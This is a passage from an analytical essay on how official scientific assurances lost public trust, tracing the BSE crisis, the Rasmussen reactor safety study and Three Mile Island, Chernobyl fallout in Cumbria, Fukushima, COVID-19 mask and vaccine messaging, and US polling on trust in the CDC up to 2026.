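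Phillips was reluctant to blame individuals, but he listed their mistakes. Pennington counted 18 by doctors, 15 by vets, five by scientists, 17 by other civil servants and four by ministers. Experts therefore made nearly two thirds of the mistakes, which makes it hard to blame only politicians for misusing honest science. Both chief medical officers of the period, Donald Acheson and then Calman, had given the public the impression that eating beef carried no risk.

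Van Zwanenberg and Millstone judge the government more harshly, on much of the same evidence. They argue that MAFF claimed to be protecting public health while it "covertly subordinated" that aim to selling beef and holding down public spending. Phillips had concluded that MAFF's policy did not favour producers over consumers, which they find hard to reconcile with the documents. They think the underlying problem was that one ministry had to both promote an industry and protect people from its products. They add that European countries that gave one ministry both jobs, such as Ireland, generally took fewer precautions than countries that divided or shared them, such as Austria.

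The two accounts differ mainly over motive. MacGregor's refusal to pay £1.5 million strongly supports van Zwanenberg and Millstone's account, since his stated reasons were money and exports. A sincere belief that the risk was remote could still explain much of what followed. Weighing costs was also not wrong in itself, when the complete remedy would have cost at least £12 billion. But sincerity does not excuse the words "perfectly safe", because SEAC had just advised that nobody could say such a thing. Even if Phillips was right that ministers did not lie, they gave false reassurance by claiming more certainty than the evidence allowed. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone suggest that MAFF could have admitted that some risk remained and that removing all of it would cost too much. That would have let it tighten the rules later without contradicting itself.

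### What the crisis cost

By October 2000, more than 80 people had died or were dying of vCJD, and the British total eventually reached 178 deaths. In the late 1990s nobody knew whether the death toll would be closer to a hundred or a million. Experts had at first underestimated the danger, and the most alarming forecasts after 1996 were thousands of times too high.

The market for British beef shrank by an estimated 36 per cent in real terms in the year after the announcement, counting lost exports and lower sales at home. Exports had been worth £700 million a year. The government expected to spend £4.2 billion on the crisis between 1996 and 2001, mostly to compensate farmers and other businesses. Distrust did not cause all of these losses. Much of the government's spending went towards keeping older cattle out of the food supply, which the disease itself made necessary, and a frank warning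 in 1990 would also have hurt sales.

Foreign governments stopped trusting Britain's assurances that its beef was safe. The European Union banned exports of British beef to any country in March 1996. It let certified herds in Northern Ireland resume exports in June 1998 and opened a wider scheme to the whole United Kingdom in August 1999. France kept its own ban until October 2002, relying on its new national food agency rather than the EU's scientific advisers, who had accepted the British safeguards. The EU removed its last special restrictions in May 2006, and the United States did not readmit British beef until 2020. The French were also angry that Britain had kept exporting the suspect feed after banning it for its own cattle in 1988. Sales of meat and bone meal to the rest of the European Community doubled the following year, to about 25,000 tonnes.

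At home, Tony Blair's government moved responsibility for food safety from MAFF to the Food Standards Agency, an independent body whose main purpose was to protect consumers. The agency began work in April 2000, held its board meetings in public and published its advice to ministers. MAFF closed in 2001. The BSE crisis therefore counts as a collapse of trust, at least in official statements about beef, because the loss of credibility lasted for years, affected governments, businesses and consumers, and changed who made decisions about food safety.

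Even the new agency struggled to be open. The Lancet complained that in October 2000 the agency had quietly lifted part of the ban on calves' offal. Phillips and other experts met at the Royal Society the next spring. *The BSE Inquiry* (2001), the Foundation for Science and Technology's summary of their discussion, recorded social science evidence that openness was necessary but not sufficient for winning trust.

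### Trust in people and trust in procedures

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how governments use science, calls what happened in 1996 "civic dislocation", meaning that citizens turned away from the government as a source of credible information about health and safety. They still needed assurances, and companies supplied some. Food businesses withdrew suspect beef, and McDonald's switched to meat from Argentina.

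She argues that the collapse took this form because of how the British decide whom to believe. In her account, British experts earn trust through experience and a record of public service, so the government turned to a small group of respected people under Southwood. Americans start from distrust and want to see a method. Because opponents can challenge regulators in court, American agencies prefer techniques that look objective, such as numerical risk assessment. The inquiries after each country's disaster seem to fit this pattern. Phillips spared officials who had done their honest best, and told readers hoping for "villains or scapegoats" that they would be disappointed. The American commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 put much of the blame on analysts' failure to use standard methods for anticipating an attack.

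If Jasanoff is right, Gummer's burger and Calman's promise to go on eating beef were natural for British officials to offer but risky, because a personal guarantee gives outsiders no published method in which to look for a faulty step and correct it, only a person to examine. Her evidence is only suggestive, since she compares a food scandal with a terrorist attack, and such different disasters might have led to different kinds of inquiry in any country. Britain's reforms also relied heavily on procedure, with public meetings, published advice and a code of practice for scientific committees. Jasanoff nevertheless thinks they left the underlying British faith in trusted public servants intact.

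### Whether BSE caused later scares

Two further disputes over official assurances followed within a few years. British shoppers turned against genetically modified (GM) food in the late 1990s. Many parents refused the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine after a 1998 paper in The Lancet, later retracted, suggested a link between the vaccine and autism. BSE may have contributed to both disputes, since ministers and government scientists were again telling people that something was safe. Some participants in the Royal Society discussion saw a general change of attitude, and one remarked that the public no longer believed scientists who said there was "no evidence" of harm.

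The order of events is consistent with this explanation but does not establish it. Jasanoff says only that the dispute over GM crops showed that the state and its citizens still disagreed about how to establish facts under uncertainty. Another participant in the Royal Society discussion pointed out that GM food offered shoppers no obvious benefit, while mobile phone sales had kept rising despite warnings about possible health effects. If BSE had led the British to reject all official assurances, phone sales should have suffered too. Someone who had run focus groups also reported that a surprising number of people still thought the government would not call something safe if it wasn't.

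The MMR figures also suggest a specific cause. In England, the share of children vaccinated by their second birthday fell from 92 per cent in 1995–96 to 80 per cent in 2003–04, with most of the fall coming after the 1998 paper. Uptake of the other routine infant vaccines stayed well above 90 per cent, although the same doctors and health department recommended them. Parents were rejecting MMR because of a particular alleged danger. BSE may still have made them readier to believe the allegation, and a journalist or campaigner could cite Gummer whenever a minister vouched for anything.

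To test that possibility properly, researchers would have had to question the same people before and after March 1996, as Eiser and his colleagues happened to do with the Chernobyl accident. They could then have checked whether the people who lost the most trust over beef were the ones who later refused GM food or the vaccine. Without such evidence, it is plausible but unproven that BSE contributed to either scare.

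## How nuclear safety estimates lost official backing

The BSE crisis discredited a British habit of asking the public to trust respected people. Jasanoff contrasts this with the American preference for numbers, which can also lose credibility. In October 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, published a report with the first full calculation of how likely a nuclear power plant was to have a serious accident. In January 1979 it withdrew its backing from the report's summary, the part most people had read. Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

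The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had started the study in 1972. Its 1957 report had estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people, but nobody could say how unlikely such an accident was. An unpublished update raised the figure to perhaps 45,000. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how AEC leaders hoped a new study would bury these reports. James Ramey, a commissioner who strongly supported nuclear power, had a section added that compared reactors with everyday dangers, and that section became the summary.

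The AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct the work. He warned that the results would lack precision, and Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" But in September 1973, almost a year before the draft came out, Rasmussen told Congress that he expected it to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power.

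### How multiplying probabilities can mislead

Rasmussen's team could not estimate the probability of a meltdown from past meltdowns, because no commercial reactor in the United States had had one. But they had records of how often pumps, valves and other parts failed, and they combined these using fault trees, a technique engineers had developed for missiles. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history named after the study's document number, explains the logic. An analyst starts with the event to be avoided and works backwards through everything that could cause it. If any one of several failures would be enough, the analyst adds their probabilities, which is accurate enough when they are small. If several parts must fail together, the analyst multiplies the probabilities, which is valid only if the failures are independent.

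Suppose a plant has three emergency generators, any one of which can keep the cooling pumps running, and each fails on one occasion in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

Now suppose that all three stand in the same basement, and that on one occasion in 1,000 a flood disables them together. Each generator still fails one time in 100 (0.001 from floods and 0.009 from faults of its own), so its individual record looks the same as before. But the chance of losing all three is now about

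0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.001, or one in 1,000.

The first answer was too low by a factor of 1,000, and a fourth generator in the same basement would hardly help, because the same flood could disable it too. Engineers call the flood a common cause of failure. Common causes are one reason to doubt very low estimates of risk, such as General Electric's claim that a reactor had less than a one in 400 trillion chance of failing to shut down when needed. Wellock reports that other experts put the chance between one in 100 and one in 10,000, and that Hanauer called the company's figure "nonsense".

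### The comparison with meteorites

The executive summary of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year for the 100 reactors that the Atomic Energy Commission expected by 1980. It put the chance of an accident that killed 1,000 or more people at one in a million per year for all 100 reactors together, the same as the chance that a meteor would hit an American population centre and kill 1,000 people.

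Readers could easily confuse the two figures. At one in 200 a year, the chance of at least one meltdown in 30 years is about 14 per cent, far higher than the chance of a meteorite hitting a city. The figures were consistent because the study predicted that most meltdowns would kill no one. But in 1979 the journalist Jim Lehrer introduced a television discussion, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, by telling viewers that Rasmussen had found a serious nuclear accident to be about as likely as a meteor hitting a city.

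The comparison was also uneven. Insurers and governments had counted the deaths from air crashes and hurricanes, while Rasmussen's team had calculated the reactor deaths from a model. The graphs showed only deaths soon after an accident. A table several pages later gave an estimate of 170 extra cancers a year for a few decades after an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year.

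Notes under the summary's graphs said that the probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. The summary also acknowledged that nobody could prove the team had considered every accident, but said the team was unlikely to have missed an important one. The NRC's press release described the study as "soundly based and impressive work".

### The review and the withdrawal

Scientists' complaints led Morris Udall, a congressman who oversaw nuclear policy, to ask for a review. The NRC appointed seven experts, including past critics and defenders of Rasmussen's study, under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the fault-tree method sound and recommended using it more widely. They could not tell whether Rasmussen's probabilities were too high or too low, but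 they were certain he had greatly understated the uncertainty.

The team had given operators too little credit for improvising in an emergency, which made reactors look more dangerous. It had also handled failures with a common cause poorly, which probably made reactors look safer. Finally, it had studied two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without allowing for the extra uncertainty.

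The worst calculation concerned control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they slide into the core. A single rod failed about one time in 10,000. If rods failed independently, three neighbouring ones would all fail one time in a trillion. If one failure in 100 had a cause that also disabled the other two rods, the figure would be one in a million. Rasmussen's team multiplied the two figures and took the square root, which gave one in a billion. An ordinary average would have been about 500 times higher, and the team had no good evidence for preferring either method. Lewis and colleagues wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind." The practical effect was probably smaller, since the failure rate of the whole shutdown system, as estimated from operating experience, was only four or five times the study's figure.

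In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had been the common cause of failures in several safety systems that were supposed to back one another up. Staff had to improvise to keep the core covered with water. Rasmussen's study did not present fire as an important danger.

The NRC accepted the criticisms. On 18 January 1979 its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement withdrawing "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the summary. The commission no longer regarded the overall estimate of accident risk as reliable, though it still wanted to use the method more widely. It told staff to send the Lewis report to everyone known to have received the original study, and to find out which past licensing decisions had relied on that study.

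In the television discussion a few days later, Lewis explained that experts had become less sure how safe reactors were, but had not found them to be less safe than people had thought. Henry Kendall, a physicist and co-founder of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which was critical of the nuclear industry, said the industry's claim that reactors were proven safe had "essentially been demolished". John Taylor of Westinghouse, which sold reactors, replied that plant safety had never depended on Rasmussen's numbers. Lewis's reading was the most accurate but the hardest to fit in a headline. Kendall was right that the evidence no longer ruled out serious danger, though he acknowledged that it did not establish such danger either.

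### How an accident restored the study's reputation

On 28 March 1979 a valve at Three Mile Island stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The containment building kept nearly all the radioactivity inside.

The Three Mile Island accident revived the study. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the danger than the huge pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this finding. In *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short account on the NRC's website, the agency's historian, Wellock, describes risk assessment as dead for the two months between the NRC's statement and the accident. The commissions that investigated the accident then called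 for more risk assessment, and it slowly returned to regulation.

The NRC also corrected some of what had gone wrong. In 1989 it set up a committee of American and foreign experts to review the study's successor, explaining that the report's "quality and credibility are of critical importance". In 1995 it formally endorsed probabilistic risk assessment, which is now central to its work. By then staff were mainly using the method to find weak points in plants, where a ranking of dangers is useful even if the absolute numbers are poor. But the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that risk assessments still assumed fewer mistakes by workers than experience showed.

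The Three Mile Island accident supported Rasmussen's ranking of the dangers better than his estimate of how often meltdowns would happen. American reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then. At his headline rate of one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing one so soon was about 2 per cent, and at the pessimistic end of his range (one in 4,000) it was about 10 per cent. The accident was therefore some evidence that the headline figure was too low, but it could also have been bad luck. His ranking of the dangers was a prediction made in advance, although a study that covers thousands of accident sequences is likely to include something resembling whatever happens.

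It is fairer to judge Rasmussen's ranking, probability and stated uncertainty separately than to judge him by the accident alone, which could have made him look either discredited or vindicated. Small probabilities are particularly hard to judge from one event, and the same is true of estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe.

### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

Scientists can also lose trust without publishing a probability. In May 1986, rain brought radioactive caesium from Chernobyl down on the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, where farmers depend on selling their lambs in late summer and autumn. Government scientists said there would be no effects. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas. Scientists expected the ban to last about three weeks, but the government then extended it indefinitely. *Misunderstood misunderstanding*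 (Wynne, 1992) draws on interviews with the farmers to explain why many stopped believing the scientists.

The scientists had based their prediction on clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants cannot absorb it. The Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, where caesium passes back into the grass and then into the sheep. About 150 Cumbrian farms were still under restrictions when Wynne wrote, and the last British restrictions ended in 2012.

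Few farmers could have found the soil chemistry mistake themselves, but they could recognise mistakes about sheep. Officials advised them to keep lambs on the cleaner valley grass for longer, but there was so little of it that the flocks would soon have stripped it bare. When scientists fenced sheep into plots to test a mineral that might absorb the caesium, farmers warned that hill sheep lose condition if they cannot roam. The scientists ignored the warning, then quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given. Unlike most laypeople, these farmers could check part of the experts' work, and the mistakes they found gave them some reason to doubt the rest.

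Unlike the students who judged Slovic's imaginary plant, the farmers also remembered an earlier accident. The affected hills are near the Sellafield nuclear complex, where a reactor caught fire in 1957 and the authorities hid much of what happened. Many farmers suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield. Scientists replied that the mixture of caesium isotopes identified Chernobyl as the source, but later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from there. The rest came from sources including the 1957 fire and nuclear weapons tests. When Wynne asked farmers why they doubted the scientists, many brought up 1957.

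Wynne's interviews cannot show how common these views were. Some farmers also accused the authorities of knowing all along how long the contamination would last, and others of never trying to find out. Either way, the farmers could see that the scientists had been too confident and had not admitted their mistakes.

### Fukushima and the "myth of safety"

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded most of the emergency generators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in north-east Japan. The plant lost cooling, and three reactors melted down. Lewis and colleagues had listed tsunamis among common causes in 1978.

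The Japanese government's Investigation Committee reported in its *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012) that nobody had comprehensively analyzed the danger from tsunamis at Japanese plants. The committee blamed a "myth of safety" among the government and plant operators, who believed that a severe accident could never happen in Japan. As a result, TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima plant, had not properly trained its staff for a loss of power at several reactors at once.

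A separate inquiry for the Japanese parliament went further. Its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" in the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012). The bureaucracy that promoted nuclear power also regulated it, and the industry had resisted regulation and covered up small accidents. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that the inquiry found "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator served the company it was supposed to control.

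Kurokawa also blamed Japanese culture, including "our reflexive obedience". That explanation is weaker, because the same conflict of interest had existed in other countries. The AEC in America and the agriculture ministry in Britain had each promoted the industry it regulated.

Official statements after the accident made matters worse. On 12 March a senior official at the nuclear regulator correctly announced that a core might be melting. The prime minister's office complained that it had not been told first, and the regulator agreed to clear its announcements in advance. Its spokesmen then avoided the word "meltdown", and two days later one of its staff told reporters that the situation had not reached that stage. The government also kept saying that radiation would have no "immediate" effect on health, which could mean that people were safe or that they might fall ill later.

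### Distrust, costs and national policy

After Three Mile Island, the NRC stopped issuing operating licences for nearly a year and ordered changes at existing and half-built plants. But the American nuclear industry was already declining before the accident in 1979, so this loss of confidence did not start the decline. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only four in 1975, and they eventually cancelled every one they ordered between 1974 and 1978. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and borrowing had become expensive. Distrust probably made the decline worse, since stricter rules delayed construction and each year of delay added interest.

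Distrust had a clearer effect in Germany. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the working lives of the country's reactors. Within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, it ordered the oldest ones to shut down, although neither the cost of nuclear power nor the condition of the German plants had changed. In May 2011 the government's reactor safety experts reported that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and power failure. Their assessment no longer decided the question, and parliament instead followed an ethics commission Merkel had appointed, which included church leaders and social scientists and recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade. The last three reactors closed in April 2023. But Germans had campaigned against nuclear power since the 1970s, and an earlier government had passed a phase-out law in 2002, so Fukushima largely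 revived an existing policy.

Japan had 54 reactors before the accident. It created a more independent regulator in 2012, and from September 2013 to August 2015 no reactor was running. By early 2026 utilities had restarted 15, including one owned by TEPCO. The restarts do not prove that the public had regained its trust, because imported fuel was expensive, especially after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the government wanted the electricity. Financial reasons also kept some reactors shut, as owners scrapped older ones that would not have earned back the cost of meeting the new safety standards.

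France still gets about two thirds of its electricity from nuclear power. Its parliament voted in 2015 to cut that share to 50%, then dropped the target in 2023. Successive governments have largely continued to defer to the country's nuclear engineers, but replacing so many working reactors would also have been very expensive. New reactors have been expensive too, even with official support. The state-controlled utility EDF began building one at Flamanville in 2007, expecting to spend €3.3 billion and finish in 2012. It connected the reactor to the grid in December 2024, after the cost had roughly quadrupled. Part of the delay came from faulty welds that the French regulator made EDF repair.

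## How COVID advice divided the public over scientific authority

The crises over beef and reactors each concerned a single industry. When COVID-19 spread in early 2020, scientists had to advise whole populations within weeks about a virus nobody had studied before. Some of their advice was bound to be wrong, and good advisers change their advice as evidence arrives. Complaints about errors and reversals are therefore weaker than complaints that officials obscured their reasons for some advice, claimed more certainty than they had, and presented political choices as scientific findings.

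### The reversal on masks

On 29 February 2020 the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, urged Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote that masks did not protect the general public from the virus, but that communities would be at risk if hospital staff could not get them. On 3 April the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, recommended that people wear cloth face coverings in public. The World Health Organization (WHO) gave similar advice in June.

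New evidence partly justified the change. By April researchers had found that people could spread the virus before they had symptoms, so it no longer made sense to reserve masks for those who felt ill. But in February there were few good trials, and the accurate answer was that scientists did not know whether masks helped the public.

The shortage was the better argument for Adams's request. Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, said in June that officials had worried about supplies for health workers. Officials could have given that reason when they asked people to leave the masks for nurses. Because they also said that masks did not work, many people later suspected that they had said what was convenient. Hardwig counted doubts about an expert's honesty among the few grounds on which a layperson may refuse to defer.

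Later trials found modest evidence in favour of masks. Researchers in Bangladesh promoted masks in about 300 villages and compared those villages with about 300 others. Mask-wearing rose from 13 to 42 per cent, and symptomatic infections confirmed by blood tests fell by about 9 per cent. In a Danish trial, 1.8 per cent of people advised to wear masks caught the virus, compared with 2.1 per cent of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Meanwhile, officials had gone from understating the benefits of masks to overstating them. In September 2020 the CDC's director, Robert Redfield, told senators that a mask might protect him more reliably than a vaccine.

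### Claims that were too certain

On 28 March 2020 the WHO announced on Twitter, as a "FACT", that COVID-19 was not airborne. It believed the virus travelled mainly in droplets that fall to the ground within a metre or two. Yet on 10 March, 61 members of a choir in Skagit County, Washington, had rehearsed for two and a half hours with one singer who had cold symptoms. Fifty-three of them became ill and two died. The outbreak was a strong reason not to rule out airborne spread, though it was not proof, because droplets and shared chairs might have explained some of the infections.

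In July 2020, 239 scientists backed an appeal for health authorities to take airborne spread seriously. The WHO then accepted that it might happen in crowded rooms, and by the end of 2021 the organization was using the word "airborne" itself. In the meantime, people disinfected their groceries, shops put up plastic screens, and ventilation got too little attention.

Officials also overstated how well vaccines prevent infection. The first large trials, in late 2020, found that two of the vaccines prevented about 95 per cent of symptomatic cases, but the researchers had not designed them to measure whether vaccinated people could pass on the virus. On 29 March 2021 Rochelle Walensky, by then the CDC's director, said on television that the agency's data suggested vaccinated people "do not carry the virus". The CDC had just published a study of nearly 4,000 health workers and other essential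 staff in which full vaccination reduced infections by 90 per cent. Some vaccinated people had still been infected, and the CDC qualified her remark within days. Yet in July President Biden told a television audience that they would not get COVID if they were vaccinated.

That same month, a large outbreak occurred in Provincetown, Massachusetts. Of 469 cases among the state's residents, 74 per cent were in fully vaccinated people. This figure depends on how many people were vaccinated, but many readers took it to mean that the vaccines had failed. Suppose that 90 of 100 guests at a party are vaccinated, that half of the unvaccinated guests catch the virus, and that the vaccine cuts the risk by 70 per cent. Five unvaccinated guests and about 13.5 vaccinated ones would be infected, so vaccinated people would make up 73 per cent of the cases even though the vaccine worked well.

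The vaccines became much worse at preventing infection. British researchers estimated that, against the Omicron variant, two Pfizer doses prevented about 65 per cent of symptomatic cases in the first weeks after vaccination and under 10 per cent after six months. Protection against severe illness lasted much better. Officials had been right about the most important benefit, but many governments had also defended vaccine mandates by arguing that vaccinated people would not infect others, and that argument was now far weaker.

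### Schools and "following the science"

Most countries closed their schools in March 2020, before anyone knew how badly the virus would affect children. By summer, doctors knew that children seldom became seriously ill. In June, the American Academy of Pediatrics advised that schools should aim to bring pupils back. President Trump demanded the same in July, and reopening became a partisan issue. Many school districts, mostly in Democratic areas, taught remotely well into 2021.

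School closures had both benefits and harms. In spring 2020 Sweden kept schools open for pupils under 16 and taught older ones remotely. Researchers who compared the two groups found that teachers in the open schools were about twice as likely to become infected as those teaching remotely, and that parents of pupils attending in person faced a slightly higher risk. In the United States, pupils at high-poverty schools that stayed remote for most of the 2020–21 school year lost roughly half a year of progress in maths.

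Researchers could estimate these effects, but deciding how many infections among teachers should outweigh half a year of a poor child's education required a value judgment. Officials who said that science required schools to close, or to open, concealed that judgment. In May 2021 a conservative group released emails showing that the CDC had put wording suggested by a teachers' union into its guidance on schools. Governments normally consult unions on workplace policy, but the union's influence looked bad in a document that the agency had presented as science.

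British ministers said throughout 2020 that they were "following the science". Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he had at first welcomed the phrase but soon found it "a millstone round our necks". The inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, reported in November 2025 that scientists had given high-quality advice at great speed, but that ministers had limited its usefulness by failing to set clear objectives. Scientists can estimate which measures would halve infections, but they need ministers to decide what the measures should achieve.

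Ministers also did not always seek or follow scientific advice. In August 2020 they subsidised restaurant meals without first consulting their chief scientific advisers. In September they rejected their scientists' proposal for a short lockdown, then imposed a longer one in November. Some people still blamed Whitty and Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, for the restrictions and abused them. Lord Phillips had criticised ministers for sheltering behind SEAC in the same way during the BSE crisis.

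### Who lost trust, and in whom

The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether they are confident that scientists act in the public's interest. The share with at least a fair amount of confidence fell from 87 per cent in April 2020 to 73 per cent in October 2023, then recovered to 76 per cent in 2024 and 77 per cent in 2025. Republicans accounted for most of the decline. Their confidence fell from 85 to 66 per cent between 2020 and 2024, while Democrats' fell from 91 to 88 per cent.

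The parties began to diverge long before the pandemic. In 1975, Gallup found that 72 per cent of Republicans and 67 per cent of Democrats had high confidence in science. By 2021, the figures were 45 and 79 per cent.

Trust in doctors fell further. In *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Perlis and colleagues (2024) analyzed surveys of more than 440,000 adults across the 50 states. The share who trusted physicians and hospitals "a lot" dropped from 71.5 per cent in April 2020 to 40.1 per cent in January 2024, with declines in every demographic group they examined. When asked why, many people with little trust said that doctors put money before patients or gave poor care, complaints that long predate COVID-19.

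April 2020 is also an unusually high starting point, because people rallied behind doctors at the start of the pandemic. According to Gallup, confidence in the medical system rose from 36 per cent in 2019 to 51 per cent in 2020, then fell to 32 per cent by 2025. Most of that drop reversed the earlier rise. *One Year In* (2026), by Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, shows a similar pattern in views of childhood vaccines. The share of Americans who thought them "very safe" rose from 54 per cent in 2019 to 70 per cent in 2022, then fell to 57 per cent in 2026.

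People around the world still tended to trust scientists after the pandemic began. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna et al., 2025) surveyed nearly 72,000 people in 2022 and 2023 and found that average trust was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. No country had low trust overall, and the United States scored 3.86, above the average. However, a single survey cannot show whether trust had fallen, and people may think well of scientists in general while ignoring the ones who advise their government.

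Trust in the CDC has suffered much more. Drew Altman, president of the health research organisation KFF, said in Healthcare Purchasing News' *Poll Finds Public Trust in CDC At Its Lowest Point* (2026) that 85 per cent of Americans, and 90 per cent of Republicans, had trusted the agency six years earlier. KFF later asked in its polls whether people trusted the CDC to provide reliable information about vaccines. The figures below come from reports on those polls by WYDaily (2025), Audacy (*Trust in the CDC is at its lowest in 5 years*) and KFF itself (2026).

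| Date of KFF poll | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 63% | 88% | 40% |
| Spring 2025 | 59% | 70% | 51% |
| September 2025 | 50% | 64% | about 40% |
| January 2026 | 47% | 55% | about 40% |

Trust in the agency then held steady for six months, according to a later KFF poll.

The Harvard poll, which asked about health recommendations in general, found an even steeper fall, from 77 per cent in spring 2025 to 50 per cent a year later. OrthoAtlanta's *Trust In CDC Plummets Under Trump Administration, New Poll Shows* reports that trust in this poll dropped from 92 to 34 per cent among Democrats and from 77 to 47 per cent among independents, but rose from 63 to 67 per cent among Republicans. The two polls differ on which party now trusts the CDC more. The wording of the questions may explain some of the difference, since a Republican who doubts what the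 agency publishes about vaccines may still like its new advice on diet. Both polls show a large loss of trust among Democrats after Trump returned to office in January 2025.

Americans' confidence in scientists has divided along party lines and partly recovered. But their trust in the CDC's vaccine advice has collapsed, in the sense that the fall has lasted, spans several groups and changes what institutions do. Republicans and Democrats lost that trust at different times and for different reasons.

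### Errors or politics

Officials' mistakes alone cannot explain why the parties diverged. Democrats and Republicans heard the same mask advice and vaccine claims, but only Republicans lost much confidence in scientists. A Bayesian reasoner should also lose little trust in advisers who reverse themselves, because even the best advisers would often have to change their minds about a new disease.

Politicians and broadcasters influenced how people interpreted the mistakes. Trump mocked masks and quarrelled publicly with Fauci. Economists compared two programmes on Fox News, a conservative channel. Tucker Carlson warned viewers about the virus from early February 2020, while Sean Hannity played it down until mid-March. Areas where more people watched Hannity had more cases and deaths in the first months. The economists used accidents of scheduling to separate the programmes' effect from differences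 between their audiences. They measured illness, not trust, but their result shows that broadcasters could change how people responded to the virus. Cologna and colleagues found that people on the political right trusted scientists less in the United States and some other Western countries, but not everywhere, so being conservative does not in itself make people distrust science.

Evidence also suggests that politics was not the whole cause. Trust in doctors fell in groups of every kind. In KFF's polls, Republicans' trust in the CDC rose to only 51 per cent under Trump and then fell back, when it should have returned to about 90 per cent if they only cared which party ran the agency. Resentment over masks, mandates and schools could explain this, but so could the new health secretary's attacks on the agency.

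Democrats' loss of trust also looks partisan, but they had a better reason for it than a change of president, because the government had dismissed the experts whose advice they had trusted. Politics probably explains most of the gap between the parties, but officials also made real errors that critics could cite. Nobody has measured the two effects separately. Doing so would have required following the same people from before the pandemic and recording which errors they heard about and from whom.

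### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a panel of outside experts, had advised the American government since 1964 on who should get which vaccines. IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) describes how it worked. Small groups reviewed the evidence, and the full committee discussed it in public, voted, and sent recommendations to the CDC's director. Those the director adopted influenced what insurers covered. The committee also decided which vaccines a federal programme would provide for children whose families might be unable to afford them. States usually followed its advice, so most American parents deferred to it whether or not they had heard of it.

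In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had campaigned against vaccines for years, dismissed all 17 members of the government's vaccine advisory panel and chose replacements. He said a clean sweep was needed to restore public confidence in vaccine science, and he accused the old members of conflicts of interest. Such conflicts are a legitimate reason to doubt experts, but outsiders had as much reason to doubt the new members. On 16 March 2026 a federal judge, Brian Murphy, found that Kennedy had broken a law requiring balanced advisory panels and had picked "distinctly unqualified" people (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*).

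By then the government had withdrawn much of its old vaccine advice. In 2025 it stopped recommending routine COVID-19 vaccines for children, and that December it dropped the recommendation that every newborn be vaccinated against hepatitis B. On 5 January 2026 the CDC removed four more vaccines, including those against flu and rotavirus, from the list it recommended for all children. Together, these changes cut the list from 13 vaccines to 7.

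Murphy blocked the January cuts, set aside the new committee's votes and barred 13 of its members from serving. The government appealed only against the ban. At a hearing on 6 October, some appeal judges doubted whether Murphy had justified it. By then, the committee had not met since his ruling. In November, the Department of Health and Human Services was still inviting nominations for new members, due by 31 December.

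The White House had also tried to get around the courts. KFF's *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) describes an executive order that called for separate measles, mumps and rubella vaccines and a new task force to advise on the vaccine schedule. KFF expected the order to have little immediate effect, partly because many states no longer followed federal advice.

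### How rival authorities formed

Doctors still had to tell parents which vaccines their children needed, and the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) already published a schedule they could use instead of the CDC's. In January 2026 the AAP broke with the CDC's schedule for the first time in 30 years, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Pediatric group breaks with CDC’s revised vaccine schedule*. The AAP's schedule covered 18 diseases, while the CDC's new one covered 11. Brown (2026) reported in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* that by summer many pediatricians felt they could no longer direct families to the CDC, and that some were writing their own guidance.

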